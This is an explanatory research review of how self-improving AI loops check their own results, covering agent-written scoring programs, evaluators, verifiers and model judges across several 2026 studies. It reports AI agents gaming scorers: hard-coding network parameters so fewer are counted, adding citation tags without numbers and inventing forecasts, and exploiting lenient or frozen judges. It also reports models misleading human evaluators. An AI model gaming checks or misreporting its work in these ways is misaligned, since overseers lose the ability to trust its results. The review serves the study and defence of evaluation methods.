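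In the second run, all three checks missed a reversed score. The task concerned sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any input in order, and the record for 31 inputs was 180 comparisons. The agent entered the ends of the score range in the wrong order, so networks with more comparisons scored higher. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking network with 179 would have scored 0.364. Calibration checked that the program counted comparisons correctly, but not that fewer comparisons earned a higher score. The auditor assumed the range was in the right order. The blind re-check covers only the highest-scoring solution, so it would have skipped a network with 179 comparisons.

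Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in another task, and now plans to check that better calibration cases get better scores. That would catch the mistake, but all three checks can still miss a misunderstanding of the problem itself, because one agent writes the problem statement, the scoring program and the calibration cases. The agent that does the re-check reads the same misunderstanding in the statement. Only the auditor compares the task with outside sources, and in the third run, limits on automated requests blocked its literature searches.

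The three runs were also an easy test. Each search started from a solution that matched the public record, and none improved on it, so no agent-written scoring program in this system has had to evaluate a new record.

### Hidden data scored by a flawed program

Ganesan wrote the scoring programs himself for the other problems. On some of them, agents optimized a public score while the kernel kept a private score on hidden data. In a task to find short round trips through a set of points, the private score rose from 0.58 to 0.88. In another, agents redesigned a circuit for matrix multiplication. The best design used 128.8 femtojoules per operation on the public workload and 130.1 on the hidden one. The original circuit used 578.9 on the public workload, so fitting that workload explains almost none of the gain.

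Problems with an exact checker had no hidden data, and their private score came from running the same checker again. Such a rerun can catch a false report by the agent but not a flaw in the checker.

Agents gamed these hand-written scoring programs four times. In one task, they had to build the smallest neural network that adds two 10-digit numbers. They turned four of its five parameters into constants in the code, so the scoring program counted only one. Hidden addition problems would not have exposed this, because the network still added correctly.

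In a search for planets in telescope data, an early scoring program gave credit for measurement glitches and other easy finds. When Ganesan rescored the same list of claims with a stricter program, the public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75. The lenient rules had inflated the hidden score about as much as the public one because both scores used them.

Ganesan credits the combination of hidden data and adversarial calibration with keeping the results trustworthy. The gaming cases support the calibration more strongly than the hidden data, since the repairs that worked were changes to the scoring rules. The cases also suggest that reading the agents' notes and final messages would be an easy additional check. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit there before he found it in the scores.

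Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the public score of the solution they started from. In eight of those 39, at least part of the gain came from a scoring program that Ganesan later repaired. About a fifth of the apparent improvements were therefore doubtful, even though a person had written the scoring programs.

### VeriEvolve's gate and the external verifier

In VeriEvolve, a language model writes both the evaluator, a program that inspects the end result of an agent's work, and the cases that test it. For each MCPMark task, the model describes several possible end results, such as the contents of a folder after the agent has finished. Some are correct, some are plainly wrong, and some are adversarial, meaning nearly right. The system freezes the evaluator once it accepts at least 90% of the correct cases and rejects at least 80% of the adversarial ones. A search for a better agent workflow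 then uses the evaluator to score workflows.

On the 30 file tasks, each evaluator was tested on one or two correct cases and at most four adversarial ones, so both thresholds in effect required a perfect result. But a perfect result on so few cases is weak evidence. An evaluator that wrongly accepts a fifth of near-misses has about an even chance of rejecting three in a row (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Nine tasks had no adversarial cases.

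Li and colleagues then compared the frozen evaluators with MCPMark's human-written verifiers. The two agreed on all 141 cases that the system had generated and on 113 of 122 different end results that agents produced during the search. The evaluators accepted 3 of the 75 wrong results and rejected 6 of the 47 correct ones.

One of the three false acceptances shows how a test and an evaluator can miss the same error. The agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in each of eight empty folders, but the evaluator checked only five of them. The system had generated a test case with missing placeholders, but that case removed all eight, so the five checks detected the problem. When an agent left out only the three unchecked placeholders, the evaluator accepted the result.

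The false-acceptance rate was higher among the final results. With GLM-5.2, the weaker of the two models that carried out the tasks, 12 of the 30 final results were wrong, and the evaluators accepted 3 of those 12 (25%), compared with 4% of all distinct wrong results. The search for a task ends when the evaluator accepts a result, so a wrong result that passes becomes final, while one that fails is usually replaced.

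The search still raised the share of accepted results that were correct for GLM-5.2. The evaluators accepted 8 of its results at the start, of which 6 were correct, and 21 at the end, of which 18 were correct. With Claude, they accepted all 30 final results, and all were correct. The same evaluators therefore accepted final results that were wrong 14% of the time with GLM-5.2 and never with Claude. Claude was right on 27 tasks before the search began, so there were few wrong results for the evaluators to accept.

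VeriEvolve can repair an evaluator after a false acceptance. It compares the wrong result with a correct one from Claude, turns the differences into new test cases and revises the evaluator until it handles both old and new cases. This worked for all three errors, but MCPMark's verifiers had to identify them first. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the verifiers with a rule that flags every task where the two models' accepted results differ. The rule would have caught all three errors, but it would also have wrongly flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

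The external verifiers also screened evaluators before the search. An evaluator entered the main study only if it agreed with MCPMark's verifier on at least 85% of its cases. On database tasks, 3 of the 18 evaluators that the system had frozen fell short, and a loop without an external verifier would have used them.

### Veritas and the rejection of correct work

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold for agents that write verifiers. The agent sees the task and its starting state, but no official tests, reference solution or candidates. The code that generates verifiers and the code that compares them with official verdicts never import each other, so the verdicts cannot reach the agent through an import and bias the comparison. This separation does not stop the agent from misreading a task.

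Veritas tries to improve the verifiers by telling the agent that writes them what evidence will be available when they run. If a database and a conversation both bear on a requirement, the verifier should rely on the database, because the agent being tested can claim to have done something it has not. In a simulated bank task, the employee had to log an identity check. The Veritas verifier required that record, but without these instructions the same model wrote a verifier that accepted a conversation in which the customer gave a date of birth, even though no check had been logged.

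On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the verifiers accepted at most 3% of runs in which the agent did nothing and at most 11% of cut or corrupted solutions that the official tests reject. But they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A missing verdict counts as an error in these figures, though only 7 of the 189 candidates lacked one.

With the earlier mix of 200 correct and 800 wrong candidates, pass rates of 45% and 11% would let through 90 correct and 88 wrong ones. About half of the accepted candidates would be correct, compared with 60% in the first example, even though fewer wrong candidates pass. The real share could differ, because Zhang and colleagues made most of their candidates by damaging correct solutions, and real agents' attempts may be harder to judge. They have not yet used the verifiers to guide a self-improvement loop.

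Veritas also depended on official verdicts during its development. Over 32 rounds, the researchers measured how changes to the scaffold affected agreement with those verdicts, and kept four of the changes. They did not use Terminal-Bench for this tuning.

The official verifiers also made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested those for 146 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench on solutions whose correctness they knew. On 33 tasks, the verifier accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a wrong detail, and on 23 others it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. They excluded such tasks from the comparison. Otherwise, a generated verifier that correctly rejected these solutions would have been marked wrong.

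### How much external truth each system needs

| System | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Outside evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity Machine, autonomous runs | None of 18 to 24 exploit files per audit | No valid calibration case | Published problems and current records |
| VeriEvolve, file tasks | 3 of 75 | 6 of 47 | External verdicts to admit evaluators, find their errors and confirm the correct results used in repairs |
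| Veritas, Terminal-Bench | At most 3% of empty runs and 11% of damaged solutions | At most 55% of reference solutions | Official verdicts to tune the scaffold and measure the verifiers |

The rates are not comparable across rows because an exploit file, an agent's honest attempt and a damaged solution test different things. The Infinity Machine relies least on outside evidence because its autonomous runs use problems with exact definitions. Whether a network sorts every input, for example, is a mathematical fact, so every correct checker will give the same result. The system still needs the problem definition and the current record from outside.

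File and database tasks have no such definition. Their instructions leave some requirements implicit, so someone has to decide what counts as correct. VeriEvolve shows that a loop can make progress without consulting an external verifier in every round. But 3 of GLM-5.2's 21 accepted results were wrong, despite VeriEvolve's perfect agreement on 141 generated cases.

A developer without an external verifier can get some of the missing evidence by checking accepted results by hand. If 59 randomly chosen results contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 5%. Even a small sample can reveal a problem. Checking 10 of GLM-5.2's 21 accepted results at random would have had an 88% chance of including at least one of the three wrong ones.

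## Language models as judges: the Red Queen Gödel Machine and evolved metrics

A computer can't test a research paper by running it, and most written proofs are not in a language that a computer can check. So a loop that improves such work often relies on a model judge to score each paper or proof, sometimes with a rubric (a list of criteria). In self-rewarding language models (Yuan et al., 2024), the same model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own judgments.

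Anything the judge favors, such as certain keywords, can raise a text's score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that such keywords raised the pass rate for one system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A biased judge can also affect what a loop discards. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a rule for discarding an agent's unhelpful skills (stored instructions) depends on an unbiased judge.

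### More convincing wrong answers

School mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can use them to measure how often a judge is wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, then ran a second round. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

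If *a* is the share of answers that are correct, the judge's pass rate is

*p* = *a* × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong answers accepted).

The gap *p* − *a* therefore cannot exceed 1 − *a*. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, its accuracy was 76 to 88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The 74-point gap thus applies to a model that gets most of its tasks wrong, though this is common in loops that work on hard problems.

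In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the correct ones. The judge's pass rate was not inflated and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the training method alone does not explain the false gain.

Selection has the same effect without any training. Zhou had a smaller model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and picked programs that the judge accepted. With one program to choose from, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the unit-test pass rate. With 16, the gap was 59 points, although the unit-test pass rate had risen only from 27% to 29%.

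### Other judges, panels and independent answers

A judge from another model family may not share the first judge's preferences. Zhou tested this by having other models judge the same GSM8K answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
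| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

The Llama judge accepted the fewest wrong answers, but still more than half of them. The panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone. Even if the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted about 47%, because each judge was so lenient. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that was not used in the training was also fooled more often.

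A judge from a second model family can still help rule out a gain that appears under only one judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), an agent that writes reviews got feedback from a Gemini model. When a GPT model then graded new reviews, the score also rose, from 0.58 to 0.74. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the Gemini judge, though the two models could share a bias.

In Zhou's experiment, a judge instructed to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, while one that had to write down its own answer before comparing accepted 1.2%. Zhou also used a judge to provide the training rewards, and had it solve each problem without seeing the candidate's answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

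This method requires a judge that can solve the problem. In the programming experiment, writing a solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also requires an answer that the judge can match exactly, which a research paper does not have.

### Epochs in the Red Queen Gödel Machine

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the judge improve during the search. The name comes from the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each version in the system's archive contains agents that do the work, evaluators that judge such work, and a meta-agent that edits both. The code that runs the search and records the scores stays fixed.

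The search consists of epochs. For paper writing, an epoch works as follows:

1. The system freezes one reviewer, which judges the papers of every writer until the epoch ends.
2. The meta-agent edits writers and reviewers. The system tests the new reviewers on papers that human reviewers have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers on these papers. The best one judges the next epoch, and the old reviewer stays if there is a tie.
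4. If the reviewer changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It rescores an old writer only when the search returns to it.

Freezing the reviewer makes scores within an epoch comparable. It also prevents a writer from raising its score by making its own reviewer more lenient, because the edited reviewer isn't used for scoring until it outperforms the frozen one on the human decisions. Writers can still exploit the frozen reviewer's mistakes until the epoch ends.

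Scores from different epochs don't measure the same thing. If the first reviewer accepts 60% of one writer's papers and the second accepts 45% of another's, the second writer may still be better, because its reviewer may be stricter. Rescaling the scores would not make them comparable, because the two reviewers may also use different criteria. Results of executable tests do not depend on the reviewer, so the system keeps them. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, the ranking of candidates hardly changed after a replacement, and the system eventually stopped replacing reviewers.

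### Admitting a new evaluator

The system does not simply choose the challenger with the highest accuracy. If an evaluator has judged *S* human-labeled items correctly and *F* incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*).

The score is a cautious estimate of an evaluator's accuracy, and it is lower when there is little evidence. An evaluator with 80 correct verdicts out of 100 scores about 0.73. It would beat one with five out of five, which scores 0.61, but lose to one with nine out of nine, which scores 0.74.

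The rule does not adjust for the number of challengers. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 75% has a 7.5% chance of getting nine items right in a row. With 20 such evaluators, the chance that at least one gets all nine right is about 79%. The system also reuses the same 100 papers for these comparisons, so they act like a public leaderboard, although the meta-agent never sees the results. Iacob and colleagues measured the selected reviewers on a separate set of test papers.

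For papers and one of the coding tasks, the researchers added another criterion. After each replacement, the system collects the work that the old evaluator had accepted and rewards new evaluators for rejecting it. The score becomes

½ × (accuracy on accepted human papers) + ¼ × (accuracy on rejected human papers) + ¼ × (share of the collected papers rejected).

This treats all the collected papers as bad. If 30% of them deserve acceptance and two reviewers are 90% accurate on human papers, a reviewer that rejects every collected paper scores 0.925, higher than the 0.85 for one that judges them all correctly.

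### Results outside the loop

The baseline, HGM-H, uses the same kind of search but keeps its evaluators fixed. The table compares the best agents from the two systems on tasks that neither system used in its search.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 software tasks | Tasks that pass the tests | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, 166 programming exercises | Exercises that pass the tests | 69.9% | 71.7% |
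| Paper writing, 100 papers | Average acceptance by four model reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Proof writing, 20 Olympiad problems | Average grade out of 7 from three model graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results come from executable tests, but the differences are small, at two tasks on DeepSWE and three exercises on Polyglot. Better code reviews also probably did not produce the DeepSWE gain. The search found its best coding agent after the third of eleven reviewer replacements, and every reviewer before the final one accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts were weak evidence of a patch's quality. Most of the edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared, and those edits may have helped more than the reviews did.

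The advantage in paper writing is larger, and it remains when the one panel member that came from the same search as the writer is excluded (the averages are then 25.7% and 43.7%). But the panel contained no people, and its members disagreed widely. One accepted 86 of the new writer's 100 papers, and another accepted five.

The HGM-H reviewer was the most lenient on this panel. It had matched human decisions on 88% of the human-written test papers, more than any other reviewer. It accepted 45% of those papers, compared with 64% of the baseline writer's papers and 86% of the new writer's. Its accuracy on human papers seems not to have carried over to papers written to be accepted by a model, though a less likely explanation is that the machine-written papers were better.

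With the extra criterion, the search found a reviewer that accepted 32% of the test papers and 29 to 31% of the new writers' papers. Iacob and colleagues regard this as correcting the bias toward machine-written text. The reviewer's agreement with human decisions was lower, at 80%. Equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human reviewer checked whether they were.

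The proof result is weaker. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points. At roughly the same point in the search's budget, the best agent across roles scored 3.73, the same as the baseline. Without the grader from the same search, the best agent's average falls to 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the baseline and 4.08 for a human-designed system for Olympiad problems.

### Metrics made from defect detectors

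In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a metric from small detectors that each look for one kind of defect. For example, one checks whether a program crashes, and another checks whether a database query fails to group its results. Most detectors are ordinary code, but some use a language model to answer a narrow question. Each detector reports a defect, reports none, or abstains. A typical metric combines two or three detectors and fails a piece of work if any of them reports a defect.

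The researchers tested this on Python problems, database queries and sections of analyst reports. For each task, the loop had ten labeled examples, five good and five bad, and 59 to 73 tasks without labels. A locked set of 40 to 48 tasks served as the audit. Language models propose new detectors and combinations, and the loop keeps the metric with the highest value of

*S* = *D* × *U*ʷ − λ*C*.

*D* is the metric's agreement with the ten labels, *U* is its agreement with the majority of the detectors on the unlabeled work, and *C* is its size. The constants *w* and λ set how much *U* and *C* count. The metric must also return a verdict on the labeled examples, and it must not pass everything or fail everything.

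*U* is meant to penalize a metric that fits the ten examples but behaves oddly elsewhere. The strength of the penalty depends on *w*. Suppose one metric matches all ten labels but has *U* = 0.6, and another matches nine and has *U* = 0.85. Ignoring size, the second scores higher with *w* = 1, by 0.77 to 0.60. With *w* = 0.25, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for reports, the first scores higher, by 0.88 to 0.86. A metric with a high *U* can still be wrong, because most of the detectors can miss the same defect.

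For reports, the final metrics agreed with about 85% of the labels in the audit, but this figure overstates how well they work. Half of the audited sections were reference texts, which counted as good by definition, and the other half came from the original agent and almost always counted as bad. A metric could score well by telling the two sources apart. In the loop, it has to tell the agent's better sections from its worse ones.

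On Python problems, agreement with the audit rose by 21 points during the search, but on database queries it was only 50%. The original agent got about 29% of these queries right, so a metric that rejected everything would probably have agreed with the audit more often. In an earlier version, most of the failed queries had not run, and agreement was 85%. After the researchers improved the agent's prompt, the remaining failures were mostly queries that ran normally but returned wrong values, which simple detectors cannot catch.

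Zhang and colleagues also used the metrics to train agents by collecting failed attempts and turning them into written skills. The agents achieved 88 to 110% of the gain that the same loop produced with real tests or, for reports, the best available rubric. This gain is little evidence of the metrics' quality, because the agents did as well on the held-out tasks when the researchers removed the safeguards and the report metric passed 94 to 100% of the training attempts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that practice alone improved the skills.

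### Can ten examples anchor a long search?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the selection of report metrics with only four, six or eight of the ten labeled examples. Agreement with the audit was 87 to 88%, compared with 85% with all ten, and they conclude that the small set is not fragile. But the report task was an easy test because a nearly optimal metric was already among the first candidates, so the labels did not have to guide a long search.

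Ten examples can expose a metric that passes everything, because it gets the five bad ones wrong. They are much less useful for comparing two fairly good metrics. A metric that misses 45% of all defects still has a 5% chance of catching all five bad examples (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), and a loop that can choose among many such metrics is more likely to find one that does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives a practical example in which developers tuned a judge on 15 folders of code until it agreed with the human labels on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 code repositories, it agreed on 51.9%.

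A loop can use such a small set to reject broken metrics, but it needs new labels if it runs for long. The most informative new examples are outputs that the current metric has just accepted, since some of them may have been accepted wrongly.

### Report tags without numbers

The report task also produced a clear case of gaming. The official rubric counted tags that link a statement to a figure in the evidence. Agents that trained on this rubric raised their score by 0.26, but about 30% of their tags had no number beside them, and some reports contained invented forecasts. When Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, compared these reports with those from before the training, it preferred the earlier ones in 88% of the pairs where it reached a clear decision.

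Zhang and colleagues added a detector for tags without numbers and changed the feedback to the agents. In a new run, the share of empty tags fell to about 1%, but the judge still chose the new reports in only 12.6% of pairs. Its explanations criticized the tags themselves, which the task required. The researchers then explained the format to the judge and had it compare all the reports again.

| Judge's instructions | Before the new detector | After the new detector |
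|---|---|---|
| General question about quality | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| Format of the reports explained | 51.5% | 77.0% |

Each figure is the share of decided pairs in which the judge preferred the trained agent's report. Better instructions for the judge alone raised that share by 39 points for the same reports, more than the repair did. The researchers wrote these instructions after seeing a result they disagreed with, so they risked adjusting the judge until it gave the result they wanted. But the explanation they added was accurate, and the repaired reports did better than the unrepaired ones under the same instructions. Having a few people read the reports could have settled which version of the judge to trust.

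### Outgrown judges and drifting judges

A fixed judge stops being useful if agents learn to satisfy it. In one experiment by Iacob and colleagues, a fixed reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers from the resulting writer, so it could no longer rank further improvements. *DecoEvo* describes a related limit of fixed rubrics, which give the loop no information about missing criteria once an agent does well on the listed ones.

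Changing the judge brings the opposite risk, drift toward easier rubrics, which *DecoEvo* also warns about. Human labels prevent this drift because a judge that accepts everything mislabels the bad examples. They work less well against a judge that becomes lenient only toward the loop's own work, as the HGM-H reviewer's 86% acceptance rate suggests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that weak or biased labels let evaluators drift, and that good labels limit how far an evaluator can improve beyond them.

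Replacing judges is therefore easiest to justify when people keep labeling the loop's recent output. Labeling 30 of the new writer's 100 papers, chosen at random, would give the human acceptance rate to within about 18 points, which is precise enough to tell whether the reviewer that accepted 86% or the one that accepted 5% was closer to human judgment. But Zhou cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their human evaluators, so people labeling proofs or technical papers need enough time and expertise to check the arguments.

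Hiding the rubric helps little if the judge's verdicts still guide the search. AlphaEvolve, for example, exploited a flawed score without information about the problem. A separate judge is more useful when the loop never receives its verdicts, as with the judge that detected the empty tags.

Where code can check part of the work, its result should override the judge's. On DeepSWE, a poor code reviewer could waste part of the search, but it could not make a failing program pass the final tests. Even a report has parts that code can check, such as whether each tag has a number beside it and whether that number matches the evidence. The judge then only has to assess what code cannot check, such as whether the conclusions follow.
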